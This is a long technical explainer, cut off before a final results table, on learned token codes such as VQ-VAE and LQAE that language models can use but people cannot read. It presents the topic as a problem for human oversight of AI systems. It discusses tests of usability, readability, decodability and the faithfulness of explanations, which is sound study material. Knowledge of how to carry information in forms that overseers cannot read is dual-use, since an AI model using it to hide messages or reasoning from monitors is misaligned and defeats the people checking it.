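# Token codes that language models can use and people cannot read

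## What it means for a code to be usable by a model but unreadable to people

A learned code maps inputs, such as photographs or paragraphs, to sequences of symbols. A neural network learns the mapping in training, and no human convention fixes what the symbols stand for. The output can look like nonsense to a person. One sequence that stands for a photograph begins "Why Butterfly UK tobacco PE appraisal" and continues similarly for 256 symbols. Liu, Yan and Abbeel (2023) printed it in an appendix to *Language Quantized AutoEncoders* and found that a language model could classify new pictures from such strings after a few labelled examples.

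Engineers use learned codes to compress pictures and sound and to pass them to language models, and some now train models to reason in similar symbols. This matters for oversight because people often check AI systems by reading the text that passes through them. The word "unreadable" is imprecise, however, since a string that follows a published table may still confuse a newcomer, and people can misunderstand what a model did even when its output is in plain English, because that output may be inaccurate. Telling such cases apart requires some knowledge of how a model takes in symbols and how a network turns a picture into them.

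### Tokens, embeddings and frozen models

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are items from a fixed list, called the vocabulary, of common words, fragments of rarer words and single characters. A separate program, the tokeniser, splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the list, so the model receives numbers rather than letters. The model first looks up each number in a table with one row per vocabulary item. Each row is that token's embedding, a vector (a list of values) set by training, and all the model's later computation operates on vectors.

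The same text can reach a model in different forms. The tokeniser normally turns "cat" into one token, but the vocabulary also allows "c" followed by "at", or three single-letter tokens. A person sees the same word each time, but the model receives a different sequence of numbers for each version, and its training data almost never contained the last two.

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models (models further trained on instructions paired with responses) on 20 benchmarks, with the input split into finer tokens at random or into single characters. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance with random splits and 90.8% with single characters. Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%. Unusual splits sometimes improved performance. When the digits of long numbers were grouped in threes from the right, Llama's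 score on ten-digit addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Models trained only on raw text responded to the same inputs with misspelled words, such as "haviin" for "having". Yet the raw-text version of Llama-3.1-8B could repeat an oddly cut word correctly 90.8% of the time, so the problem was mostly in how it wrote its responses. Zheng and colleagues think that models take an oddly cut word for a misspelling, and that a model trained only to continue text then keeps misspelling. Consistent with this, neither version of Llama did much better than chance at telling an oddly cut word from a real typo.

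The result is mostly about English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the random cuts in 27 languages and found average relative drops of about 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B, with English comparatively stable. Most of the loss remained when the new cut had nearly the same number of tokens as the old one, so longer inputs do not explain most of it. These are all small models, and on a question-answering test the drop for Qwen3 shrank from 14.6% at 4 billion parameters to 10.8% at 14 billion. The letters underneath are ordinary, so no secret code is involved, but the experiments distinguish how a sequence looks to a person from how well a model's training has prepared it for that sequence.

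Neither team changed any weights to get its main results. A model whose weights stay fixed while it handles a new kind of input is called a frozen model. The user can still steer it through the input. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few worked examples before the question, and the model produces an answer that fits the pattern. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reported that the model scored 64.3% on the quiz benchmark TriviaQA with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Liu and colleagues prompted a frozen model in the same way, giving it a few of their picture strings, each followed by its class name, and then a string with the name missing.

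### Vector quantisation

A picture is a grid of brightness values, and an encoder has to turn it into items from a finite list. The usual method is vector quantisation. The encoder, a neural network, computes a vector for each patch of the picture. A lookup then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, which is a finite list of indexed vectors.

Suppose the encoder produces (0.9, 0.2) and the codebook has four entries.

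| Index | Entry | Squared distance from (0.9, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.9² + 0.8² = 1.45 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | 1.9² + 0.2² = 3.65 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | 0.9² + 1.2² = 2.25 |

Entry 1 is nearest, so the code for this patch is the single number 1. Whoever receives the code can look up (1, 0) but cannot recover the small difference between that and (0.9, 0.2), because the code doesn't record it.

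van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, trained the encoder and the codebook together with a decoder, a network that turns the code back into a picture. They named the system VQ-VAE, for vector-quantised variational autoencoder. In one experiment it reduced colour images of 128 by 128 pixels to a 32-by-32 grid of indices from a codebook of 512 entries. That is about 43 times fewer bits, and the decoded pictures looked only slightly blurrier than the originals.

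Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which for VQ-VAE has three terms:

$$L = -\log p(x \mid z_q) + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[z_e] - e \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert z_e - \mathrm{sg}[e] \rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $z_e$ the encoder's output, $e$ the nearest codebook entry, and $z_q$ the vector that goes to the decoder, which is equal to $e$. The symbol sg, for "stop-gradient", tells the training procedure to treat whatever is in the brackets as a constant. (The 2017 paper prints the first term without its minus sign; *Hierarchical Autoregressive Image Models with Auxiliary Decoders* (2019) has the version above, which is the one that makes sense as something to minimise.)

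The reconstruction term, $-\log p(x \mid z_q)$, is large when the decoder gives the original picture a low probability. Liu and colleagues write it more simply, as the squared difference between the original and decoded pictures. The codebook term moves the chosen entry towards the encoder's output, while the commitment term moves the encoder's output towards the entry, with a weight $\beta$ that van den Oord and colleagues set to 0.25. In the worked example, both terms start from the same squared distance, 0.05. With a step size of 0.1, the codebook term would move the entry from (1, 0) to (0.98, 0.04), and the commitment term would move the encoder's output from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.905, 0.19). Without the commitment term, the encoder's outputs can grow without limit and training can diverge, according to *Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders* (2019).

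Training adjusts each weight by following the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes, but the lookup blocks this gradient. If the encoder's output moves from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.21), the nearest entry is still (1, 0). The decoded picture doesn't change, so the encoder gets a gradient of zero from the reconstruction term. On the border between two entries, the lookup's output jumps and the gradient does not exist.

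The straight-through estimator gets around this problem with a deliberate approximation. In the forward pass, the decoder receives the entry nearest to the encoder's output. In the backward pass, the training procedure copies the gradient at the decoder's input unchanged to the encoder's output, as if the lookup were not there. If the copied gradient calls for a larger second coordinate, repeated steps raise it from 0.2. Once it passes the first coordinate, the nearest entry becomes (0, 1) and the patch gets a different index. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes the resulting gradients as biased but effective. *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (2023) points out that they are more accurate when the encoder's output is close to its entry, so the commitment term also improves the gradients. The overview *Generative Models* (2026) still presents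 the same lookup, copied gradient and two extra terms.

This loss has no term that favours symbols a person could understand. Training determines which index goes with which kind of patch, and any assignment works if it lets the decoder rebuild the picture. A language model's embedding table is also a finite list of indexed vectors, so it can serve as the codebook. Each index then has a word attached, which is why "butterfly" and "tobacco" appear in Liu and colleagues' string.

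### Four properties and how to test for them

A code is usable if a model does better on a task with the code than with suitable control inputs. One can test this by running the model on questions with known answers, once with the right code and again with controls such as no code, another input's code, or the same symbols in scrambled order. The choice of controls matters because a gain over no code might come from the format of the prompt, whereas a gain over another input's code has to come from something in the code itself.

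Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put a related idea into mathematics. Let $V$ be the set of prediction methods available to some observer. Then the information that $X$ gives this observer about $Y$ is

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

where $H_V(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average surprise the observer can reach when predicting $Y$ from $X$, and $\varnothing$ means no input. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer. With two equally common classes and no code, the best an observer can do is one bit. If the code lets the observer give the right class a probability of 0.8 every time, the surprise falls to 0.32 bits and the usable information is 0.68 bits.

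Classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, to whom an encrypted letter and its plain text carry the same information. Xu and colleagues point out that for any realistic reader the encrypted letter carries almost none, and that decrypting it creates usable information. Any claim that a code is usable therefore has to name the model. Measuring usable information as an average can also hide failures on particular inputs. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for single inputs, which is negative when the model would have done better to ignore the input.

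Readability is the same sort of question, but about a person instead of a model. A code is readable if someone with only the code and no decoder can answer questions about its content. Researchers can test this by giving people the code, asking what the picture shows or what the message said, and checking whether their answers are better than guesses. The result depends on who is asked. Telegraph operators can follow Morse by ear but most people cannot, so anyone who claims that a code is unreadable should say who the readers were and how long they had to learn it.

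A code is decodable if a published rule or a trained decoder can turn it back into what it came from. This can be tested by running the rule or decoder on codes that weren't used to build it and comparing the output with the originals. Realistic output is weak evidence, because a powerful decoder can add detail that wasn't in the code. van den Oord and colleagues compressed each frame from a 3D game environment into three indices, 27 bits in total. The decoded frames kept the room layout and the nearby walls, but the decoder had generated the textures. In their speech experiments, the decoded audio had the same words as the original but a different intonation. Someone who relies on a decoder to inspect a code needs to know which parts of the output came from the code.

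Faithfulness applies only to a text that is supposed to report a computation, such as a model's explanation of its answer, and means that the report is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the system reached its answer.

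For this reason Jacovi and Goldberg rule out asking people whether an explanation seems right. If people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. One test they survey is erasure, which checks that the model's answer changes when the parts of the input that the explanation marks as decisive are deleted, and stays the same when the parts it marks as irrelevant are deleted. Another is forward simulation, in which people see the input and the explanation and have to predict the model's answer. These tests are better at showing that an explanation is unfaithful than at confirming that it is faithful. Because an explanation simplifies the computation and will be wrong about it somewhere, they recommend asking how faithful it is, for which model and on which task.

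### Five kinds of code compared

| Code | Usable | Readable | Decodable | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prose | Yes | Yes, for people who know English | Nothing to decode | Needs testing wherever the text explains an answer |
| Morse code | Yes for strong models, less so for weak ones | Not at sight; yes with practice | Yes, by a public table | Same as for the text it spells |
| Base64 text | Yes for current leading models | Not at sight | Yes, exactly, by a public rule | Same as for the text it encodes |
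| Learned image code with a decoder | Yes for models trained on it; others need testing | No | Approximately, by the trained decoder | Not applicable: it stands for a picture |
| A model's internal activations | Yes, for the model that computes them | No | The input text, given full access to the model | Not applicable: they are the computation, and report nothing |

Morse is a familiar example of a code that most people cannot read at sight, even though its table is public. Anyone with the table can decode "-.-. .- -" as "cat" in under a minute. Language models have learned the table from their training data. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that Morse takes 6.9 times as many tokens as the plain text, and attributes the better models' success to how often dots and dashes appear in their training data. Mistral's models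 showed only moderate comprehension. Results differed sharply on Bacon's cipher, which also has a published table but appears far less often in training text. Publishing a code's table therefore makes the code decodable but does not ensure that a model can use it.

Base64 is a standard rule for writing computer data in 64 printable characters, and it turns "cat" into "Y2F0". *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) tested whether models could recover messages from texts that contained base64 strings. Claude recovered 86 of 87, and GPT and Gemini recovered all 87, so base64 hides almost nothing from these models. A person needs a computer to decode the same strings, but any computer can do it.

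A learned image code differs from both because its key is a neural network. Morse code has a short table, and each entry can be understood on its own. In a VQ-VAE, what index 317 contributes to the picture depends on the indices around it and on the decoder's weights. Anyone who has the weights can turn the code into a picture and look at it, but without them the code is just a list of numbers. A second training run from a different starting point would usually assign those numbers differently.

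A prompt can be recovered exactly from a model's activations, the vectors the model computes between its input and its output, although these look like the most opaque case of all. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard models of the current type, for all but a vanishing share of possible weight settings, two different prompts never produce the same final vector. The paper also presents an algorithm for recovering the prompt. Because the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, the algorithm tries candidates for the first token until the computed vector matches the observed one, then does the same for each later token. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random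 order also worked but took over an hour.

The proof treats weights and activations as real numbers, whereas actual models store them with finite precision, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes. This has not been much of an obstacle in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts with the same vector in about 5 billion comparisons, and their algorithm also recovered short prompts from coarsely rounded versions of two larger models. A more serious limit is that the algorithm requires the model's weights and the vectors at every position, which a developer has and an outsider usually lacks. It also returns the prompt, which an auditor may well have already. The vectors also contain what the model inferred from the prompt, but there is no list of candidate conclusions to try one by one.

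## Language models trained on learned image and sound codes

A developer can teach a language model to use a learned code by including the code in its training data. The model then learns the symbols as it learns words, from billions of examples of which symbol tends to follow which. This works even though the symbols mean nothing to people.

### Why the numbering of a code does not matter

Suppose an image code has 8,192 entries and someone renumbers them. Every 317 in the training data becomes 4,020, every 4,020 becomes 9, and so on, with no two entries sharing a new number. A model trained from scratch on the renumbered data will do as well as one trained on the original.

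The reason is that a token's number serves only to find its embedding and, at the output, the matching row of weights that scores the token as a possible next one. Let $\pi$ be the renumbering, $e_k$ the embedding of token $k$, and $w_k$ its output row, so that token $k$ gets the score $w_k \cdot h$ when the model has summed up the preceding tokens in a vector $h$. From any model for the original data we can build a second model with

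$$e'_{\pi(k)} = e_k, \qquad w'_{\pi(k)} = w_k$$

and all other weights unchanged. On a renumbered sequence the second model looks up the same vectors, computes the same $h$, and gives $\pi(k)$ the probability that the first model gave $k$. The two have the same loss on every sequence.

So an equally good model exists for the renumbered code, and it is just as easy to train. If the two models start with matching rows, their gradients also match, so each update keeps the rows matched and the trained models differ only in numbering. In practice, the rows start as random draws from a single distribution, so no number has an initial advantage, and renumbering the code makes no more difference than changing the random seed.

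English tokens have the same property. If someone swapped them consistently throughout a training corpus, a new model would learn the scrambled language as well as the original, but people would see gibberish.

The argument holds only if the renumbering is the same everywhere and the model has learned nothing about the symbols beforehand. A fresh shuffle for each picture would destroy the information. A model trained on English already has an embedding for "tobacco", so it makes a considerable difference whether "tobacco" or "butterfly" stands for a patch of sky. Many developers take a trained language model and add new rows to its embedding table for the image tokens. The argument still covers these tokens if their rows start as interchangeable random draws.

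Renumbering a code doesn't change which pictures share a number, and this grouping determines how much information a model can get from the code.

### A vision model trained without text

Bai, Geng and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Modeling Enables Scalable Learning for Large Vision Models*, came close to a pure test of training from scratch. They collected 1.64 billion images and video frames and no text. Their encoder turned each one into 256 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries, for a total of 420 billion tokens. They then trained models with the architecture of LLaMA, an open language model, to predict the next token. The largest had 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

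Bai and colleagues also put labels into the training data as pictures. Depth maps were already images, but human poses had to be drawn as stick figures and detected objects marked with coloured boxes. They strung up to 16 images together into a "visual sentence", for example eight photographs each followed by its depth map. After training, a user could set a task by prompting the model with seven pictures and their labelled versions, followed by a new picture. The model then wrote 256 more tokens, which the decoder turned into an image.

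In foreground segmentation, where the model marks the pixels of the main object, its output overlapped with the correct answer by 47.7% to 51.3% across four test splits. The best earlier model that took its task from example images scored 24.3% to 30.4%. Object detection improved by a similar amount. The new model also located 81.2% of keypoints correctly on a dataset it had not trained on, compared with 78.6% for StarMap, a specialised system. It did worse at adding colour to grey pictures, with a pixel error of 0.51 against 0.43 for an earlier model.

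Perplexity measures more directly how well the model had learned the code. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a model that guesses evenly among $N$ tokens has a perplexity of $N$, which would be 8,192 for this codebook. When the model predicted the next frame of a video, its perplexity fell from 62.1 to 48.4 as the number of earlier frames rose from one to eleven. The model therefore made use of the extra frames, and its uncertainty about each token was equivalent to an even choice among about 50 tokens.

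Some of the failures came from the prompts. When the prompt contained examples of a counting task, the model treated them as a change of style and drew a pear-shaped apple. It also failed to continue sequences of digits.

### Text and images in one sequence

Chameleon and Emu3, two models from 2024, handle both text and images as discrete tokens (*Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?*, 2026). Chameleon's image tokeniser has a codebook of 8,192 entries and takes 512-by-512-pixel images as input (Chan, Corona and colleagues, *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens*, 2024).

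In *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) build models of this type from Qwen3, a family of text models. They add one embedding row per image token, drawn at random from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the existing rows. They then continue training on sequences with a caption before or after its image tokens. Their largest training mixture has 6.6 million samples of plain text and 53.3 million captioned pictures. An 8-billion-parameter version with Chameleon's tokeniser averaged 60.8% on four sets of questions about pictures, close to the 61.4% of Liquid-7B, an existing model of the same kind.

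So mixed models can answer questions about pictures from the code, but the early ones did so rather badly by the standards of their day. The usual alternative is to skip the lookup and pass the vision encoder's vectors straight to the language model. These vectors are continuous, meaning that their values don't come from a finite list. Qwen2.5-VL, which uses continuous vectors and was released five months after Emu3, scored far higher than Emu3 on every test for which the table below lists both.

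### Whether discrete codes still compete with continuous features

Kelix, from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, has the strongest published scores of any fully discrete model in this comparison. The *Kelix Technical Report* (2026) attributes the weakness of earlier discrete models to the limited capacity of the code. One token from a list of 65,536 carries at most 16 bits, while the vector it replaces takes up about 2 kilobytes. Much of the vector is redundant, but it surely holds more than 16 bits of useful information. *VQRAE* (2025) supports this explanation with a comparison under matched training settings, in which other tokenisers built for both understanding and generation lost accuracy relative to a continuous baseline.

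Kelix does eight lookups per patch, each in its own codebook of 8,192 entries, which raises the capacity to 8 × 13 = 104 bits per patch. It adds the eight chosen vectors together before they enter the language model, so the patch still takes up one position in the sequence. Kelix also trains its tokeniser with a small language model attached, which has to predict text from the codes. This training favours codes that keep information useful for answering questions.

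The Kelix report compares these models, among others:

| Model | Image input | MMMU (college-level questions) | MathVista (mathematics with figures) | ChartQA (charts) | TextVQA (text in photographs) | OCRBench (reading text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3, 8B, 2024 | Discrete | 31.6 | 47.6 | – | 64.7 | 68.7 |
| X-Omni, 7B, 2025 | Discrete | 47.2 | 54.1 | 81.5 | 77.4 | 70.4 |
| Kelix, 8B, 2026 | Discrete | 54.1 | 76.5 | 83.0 | 81.4 | 86.7 |
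| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B, 2025 | Continuous | 58.6 | 68.2 | 87.3 | 84.9 | 86.4 |
| InternVL3.5, 4B, 2025 | Continuous | 66.6 | 77.1 | 86.0 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

The Kuaishou team concludes that discrete codes no longer limit how well models understand images. The scores support this for reading text, where discrete models used to be weakest, but on MMMU, Kelix scores 12.5 points below a continuous model half its size. The models also differ in their base language model and training data, so neither the gaps nor the ties can be attributed to the code alone.

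Results from later models are similar, and discrete codes have become a serious option but still do somewhat worse on the harder questions. *ARM* (2026) says that discrete models have historically lagged and reports a score of 40.2 on MMMU for its own. It describes this as on par with or above continuous models such as Bagel, but the Kelix report lists Bagel at 55.3. *LongCat-Next* (2026) turns text, images and audio into discrete tokens and claims competitive results, while the 4-billion-parameter model in *MoETok* (2026) is competitive with larger models that also use discrete tokens. According to the survey *Compression Tells Intelligence* (2026), developers choose discrete tokens less often for understanding images, and mostly when they want one model to both understand and generate them.

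A simple decoder also cannot turn Kelix's tokens back into a picture, because they capture the picture's content and not its pixels. To draw a picture, Kelix passes the language model's internal vectors to a separate image generator, which supplies the detail. Someone with only the token numbers would need to run the language model again to get those vectors.

### Why some codes are easier to learn than others

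An encoder trained to rebuild its input keeps every detail that helps with rebuilding, and many of these details are noise to a model that has to predict the next token. *LLM-Codec* (Chung, Chen and Lee, 2026) gives the example of one speaker saying "hello" twice. An audio codec (a learned encoder and decoder for sound) might encode the first as 1042, 3891, 2847, 1923 and the second as 1042, 3892, 2851, 1919. Small differences in pitch and breath have changed three of the four tokens. The numbers are only labels, so to an untrained model 3891 and 3892 are as unrelated as any other two tokens. The model has to learn each variant separately, and the number of variants multiplies over a sentence.

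Chung and colleagues added two training objectives to AUV, an existing codec that produces 50 tokens per second from a vocabulary of 20,480. Both objectives use a frozen language model, Qwen3-4B, which takes the codec's tokens as input.

1. In future token prediction, extra output layers on the language model try to predict each of the next five audio tokens. The nearest token gets 44% of the weight and the fifth gets 9%. The gradient of the error flows back through the language model into the encoder and pushes it towards tokens that are easier to predict.
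2. In semantic alignment, the language model processes a recording and its transcript separately. Training pulls the internal vectors for the two together in the middle and upper layers, and pushes the recording's vector away from those of other transcripts.

They then fine-tuned a language model on speech in each code and tested it on SALMon. Each item in this benchmark pairs a natural recording with one that changes partway through, such as to a new speaker or a different background noise. The model passes an item if it gives the natural recording a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

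| Codec | Speech distortion (lower is better) | SALMon accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WavTokenizer (large) | 1.133 | 48.3% | 148,122 |
| UniCodec | 0.830 | 50.1% | 150,197 |
| BigCodec | 0.810 | 49.4% | 156,448 |
| AUV | 0.762 | 49.4% | 159,768 |
| LLM-Codec | 0.724 | 61.6% | 4,617 |

Chung and colleagues conclude that the training objective, rather than reconstruction quality, determines how learnable a code is. AUV and LLM-Codec sound nearly alike after decoding, but their perplexities differ by a factor of 35. The gain on SALMon was uneven. Accuracy reached 71.5% when the background noise changed at random, but stayed at 48.0% on a test of whether the background suits what the speaker is saying.

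The perplexities of the other codecs are suspiciously high, however. A model that guessed uniformly at random among AUV's 20,480 tokens would score 20,480, but the trained model scored almost eight times that, near 160,000. Qwen3 also has about 150,000 text tokens, so this is roughly the score one would expect if the model had not learned that the next token would be audio and apparently spread its guesses over text and audio tokens alike.

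The setup may explain the factor of 35. The language model for LLM-Codec started with audio-token embeddings already trained alongside the codec for 25,000 steps, while the models for the other codecs started with newly added ones. When Chung and colleagues started the audio embeddings from random values, LLM-Codec's accuracy fell to 50.7%. This doesn't contradict the renumbering argument, which compares two numberings from the same kind of start. Either objective alone gave the full benefit, and so did predicting a single token ahead, which would also make sense if the trained embeddings accounted for much of it. A fairer test would train embeddings for AUV's original tokens for just as long. Without that test, we cannot treat the factor of 35 as a measure of the code.

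Image experiments by Li and colleagues give better evidence that how well a code reconstructs its input does not always match how easily a language model learns it. They treated seven tokenisers alike, with 256 tokens per picture and the same random start for the new embeddings. They compared the tokenisers mainly by how well the model predicted a caption from the image tokens. Losses on the image tokens themselves are hard to compare across codebooks, whereas captions always use the same text vocabulary.

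One experiment compared versions of a tokeniser called UniTok trained with and without an extra objective that ties pictures to their captions. The objective made reconstruction worse, raising a standard measure of the difference between original and decoded pictures from 1.86 to 2.23. But the language model learned the resulting code more easily, and particular image tokens became associated with the words for particular objects. Changing the network that scores the realism of decoded pictures improved the same measure from 0.81 to 0.51, but it did not consistently improve learning, and one question-answering score fell. Picture quality improved with each increase in codebook size from 1,024 to 16,384 entries, but the codes did not become steadily easier to learn.

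The choice of image code could also change how well the model predicted ordinary text, since the same weights have to serve both.

### How visual tokens compare with words

Chan and colleagues tested whether tokens from five image tokenisers, including Chameleon's, follow Zipf's law, as word frequencies do in most languages. Under this law, the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. In their detailed results, single tokens do not follow the law, because most occur about equally often. Only runs of three or more tokens come reasonably close to it, although the paper's abstract says that visual languages adhere to Zipfian distributions.

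Almost the whole visual token vocabulary appeared within the first 100 pictures, while captions kept introducing new words at a slowing rate. This is partly because 100 pictures, at 256 tokens each, contain 25,600 tokens, many more than 100 captions do. Huffman coding, which saves space by giving common symbols shorter strings of bits, provides a cleaner comparison. It shrank natural-language text by 34.9% and visual tokens by 2.9%.

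The evenness is partly deliberate. A codebook entry that hardly ever occurs wastes capacity, so designers use training methods that bring nearly every entry into use. Codebreakers have long attacked simple ciphers by matching the most common symbols to the most common letters, but a person can't use this method on a code whose symbols all occur about equally often.

Chan and colleagues also looked for grammar in visual tokens by fitting a type of grammar used for sentences to image captions and to the tokens of pictures from the same collection. Perplexity was 25 on the English captions and 672 on the visual tokens. This is a hard test for images because it treats a picture as a string read row by row, which puts a patch far from the one directly below it.

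The finding that tokens mostly stand for parts of objects, such as wheels, is weaker than it sounds. Guessing the label of an image region from its token worked more often for parts than for whole objects or smaller details, but still less than 7% of the time with all five tokenisers. A second measure, the share of uncertainty about the label that the token removes, was lowest for parts in every case. These results are too weak to support a useful dictionary of the tokens.

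Sound codes vary more than image codes. In *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens*, Park, Takamichi and colleagues (2026) studied 13 audio codecs on three collections of speech. They fitted an exponent that is about 2 for words. For short runs of tokens, it was 1.97 for Mimi and 2.01 for SpeechTokenizer, two codecs designed to separate out or capture what the speaker is saying, and 4.48 for WavTokenizer. However, the length of the runs differed between codecs, and for single tokens the difference between codec families was not significant. Most of the codecs also used single tokens almost evenly, much as image codes do.

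These findings do not show whether a more word-like code is easier to learn. Chan and colleagues suggest that the more Zipfian tokenisers may suit tasks that link pictures to text, but they did not test this. Even when single tokens have a flat distribution, a model can predict a lot from context, as shown by the perplexity of about 50 that Bai and colleagues reached with a codebook of 8,192.

### Continuous codes for text

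A learned code does not have to be discrete, and it can stand for text instead of a picture. *ReconSpan* (Li, 2026) replaced stretches of text with single vectors of 1,024 values. Starting at the end of a text, a decoder reconstructs the words backwards from one vector until it makes a mistake. The words it got right become one chunk, and the process repeats from there. With the strictest rule, a chunk of Wikipedia text averaged 6.5 tokens.

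Li then trained language models to continue a text from the vectors alone, and compared the results with a control in which the vectors came from a different text. Llama-3-8B sorted news stories into four topics with 74.3% accuracy, against 24.5% for the control and 72.6% for a copy of the model without this training that was given the plain text. Accuracy at predicting the exact last word of a passage was 10.0% from the vectors, 5.5% from the control and 75.8% from plain text. Extra training on that task raised accuracy from the vectors to only 20.1%.

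But the words were largely recoverable. When the decoder first turned each chunk's vector back into text, the language model got the last word right 72.5% of the time. The comparison is not exact, because the decoder worked from chunks encoded separately, while the language model's vectors also reflected everything earlier in the passage. The gap is still large enough to suggest that a code can preserve exact words that its own decoder can recover but a language model trained on the code mostly cannot.

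## Images written as strings of unrelated words for a model never trained on them

The models in the previous section all trained on the codes they used. Liu and colleagues tried to avoid that training and to connect pictures to a language model without collecting millions of captioned photographs. They chose OpenAI's text-davinci-003, from 2022, which ran on OpenAI's servers, so they could send it text but could not change its weights. Their system, the Language-Quantised AutoEncoder (LQAE), therefore writes a photograph as vocabulary items that anyone can paste into a prompt. The vocabulary comes from RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model used only to train the code.

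### From a photograph to 256 tokens

Training repeats these steps on photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, without using the labels:

1. The encoder divides a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into 16 rows of 16 patches and computes one vector for each of the 256 patches. The encoder is a vision transformer, a network in which patches exchange information, so each vector can also reflect the rest of the picture.
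2. A lookup replaces each vector with the nearest embedding in RoBERTa's table of about 50,000. It first scales all vectors to the same length, so only their direction counts.
3. The training procedure hides about half of the 256 tokens behind a placeholder.
4. RoBERTa, with its weights frozen, computes an output vector for every position. It was built to fill in missing words, so at a hidden position its output is a guess based on the visible tokens.
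5. A decoder turns the 256 output vectors back into a picture.
6. The training procedure compares this picture with the original and adjusts the encoder and decoder. The gradient passes through RoBERTa without changing it, and the straight-through estimator carries it past the lookup.

After training, the first two steps are enough to write a string for a new picture.

The loss that training lowers has three terms:

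$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert h - \mathrm{sg}[z] \rVert^2 - \alpha \log p(z \mid z_m)$$

$x$ is the picture, $\hat{x}$ the decoder's reconstruction of it, $h$ the encoder's vectors, $z$ the RoBERTa embeddings that replace them, and $z_m$ the same sequence with some tokens hidden. The first two terms are the reconstruction and commitment terms of a VQ-VAE, with $\beta$ set to 0.005. The loss omits the VQ-VAE's codebook term because RoBERTa's embeddings are fixed. The new term measures how badly RoBERTa predicts the hidden tokens, and its weight $\alpha$ is 0.001.

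The paper prints the new term with a plus sign, which would reward strings for being harder to predict. If RoBERTa's probability for a hidden token fell from 0.1 to 0.01, for example, its natural logarithm would fall from −2.3 to −4.6, lowering the loss. The plus sign is probably a misprint, because Liu and colleagues still got a working code when they raised $\alpha$ to 1 in one experiment, whereas training could have lowered the printed loss without limit. The term has little effect at its normal weight. Removing it lowered their main classification score only from 53.97% to 52.45%, and they concluded that reconstructing the picture is enough.

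Masking had more effect. Models like RoBERTa usually train with 15% of the tokens hidden, but LQAE worked best with about 50%. One likely reason is that the decoder receives only what RoBERTa can predict from the visible tokens, so the encoder does better when its tokens can be predicted from one another.

The loss favours giving similar pictures similar tokens, but Liu and colleagues point out that a picture of a dog could still become text about rivers. The string that begins "Why Butterfly UK tobacco" continues with a mix of British place names (Bristol, Birmingham), surnames (Robinson, Chapman) and fragments such as "ooth". Liu and colleagues warn in their limitations section that text people cannot interpret may be a serious problem in fields such as healthcare.

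The code is also very small. RoBERTa's vocabulary has 50,265 entries, so each token carries at most $\log_2 50{,}265 \approx 15.6$ bits, and 256 tokens carry at most about 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes. The uncompressed picture takes up 196,608 bytes, about 390 times as much. The VQ-VAE code described earlier used 1,152 bytes for a picture with a quarter as many pixels.

### The prompt and the classification scores

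To classify a picture, Liu and colleagues put its string into a few-shot prompt. With two classes and one example of each, the prompt has this form:

> Guess the name of the image from golden retriever or school bus
>
> (string for a picture of a retriever) This is golden retriever
>
> (string for a picture of a bus) This is school bus
>
> (string for the new picture) This is

The model has to continue with "school bus". It has never seen the code, so it can rely only on comparing the new string with the labelled ones and on any clues in the words themselves.

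Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) introduced both the test and the main competing system, Frozen, in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*. Frozen uses a 7-billion-parameter language model whose weights stay fixed. They trained an image encoder on about 3 million captioned pictures, passing the gradient back through the language model, so that the encoder's output would lead the model to write the right caption. Frozen gives the language model each picture as two continuous vectors placed among the word embeddings, so there is no string of words to print. Its encoder was trained on image-text pairs, while LQAE uses such pairs only as examples in the prompt.

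Liu and colleagues also tested three baselines. One used strings from an untrained LQAE. Another turned each picture into ASCII art of 64 by 64 characters. The third fitted a linear classifier to the labelled examples, using features from an encoder trained only on pictures, and did not use a language model.

The table shows percentage accuracy with two classes. The final column averages seven settings: the four shown, two in which the prompt repeated a single example more often, and one with no instruction naming the labels.

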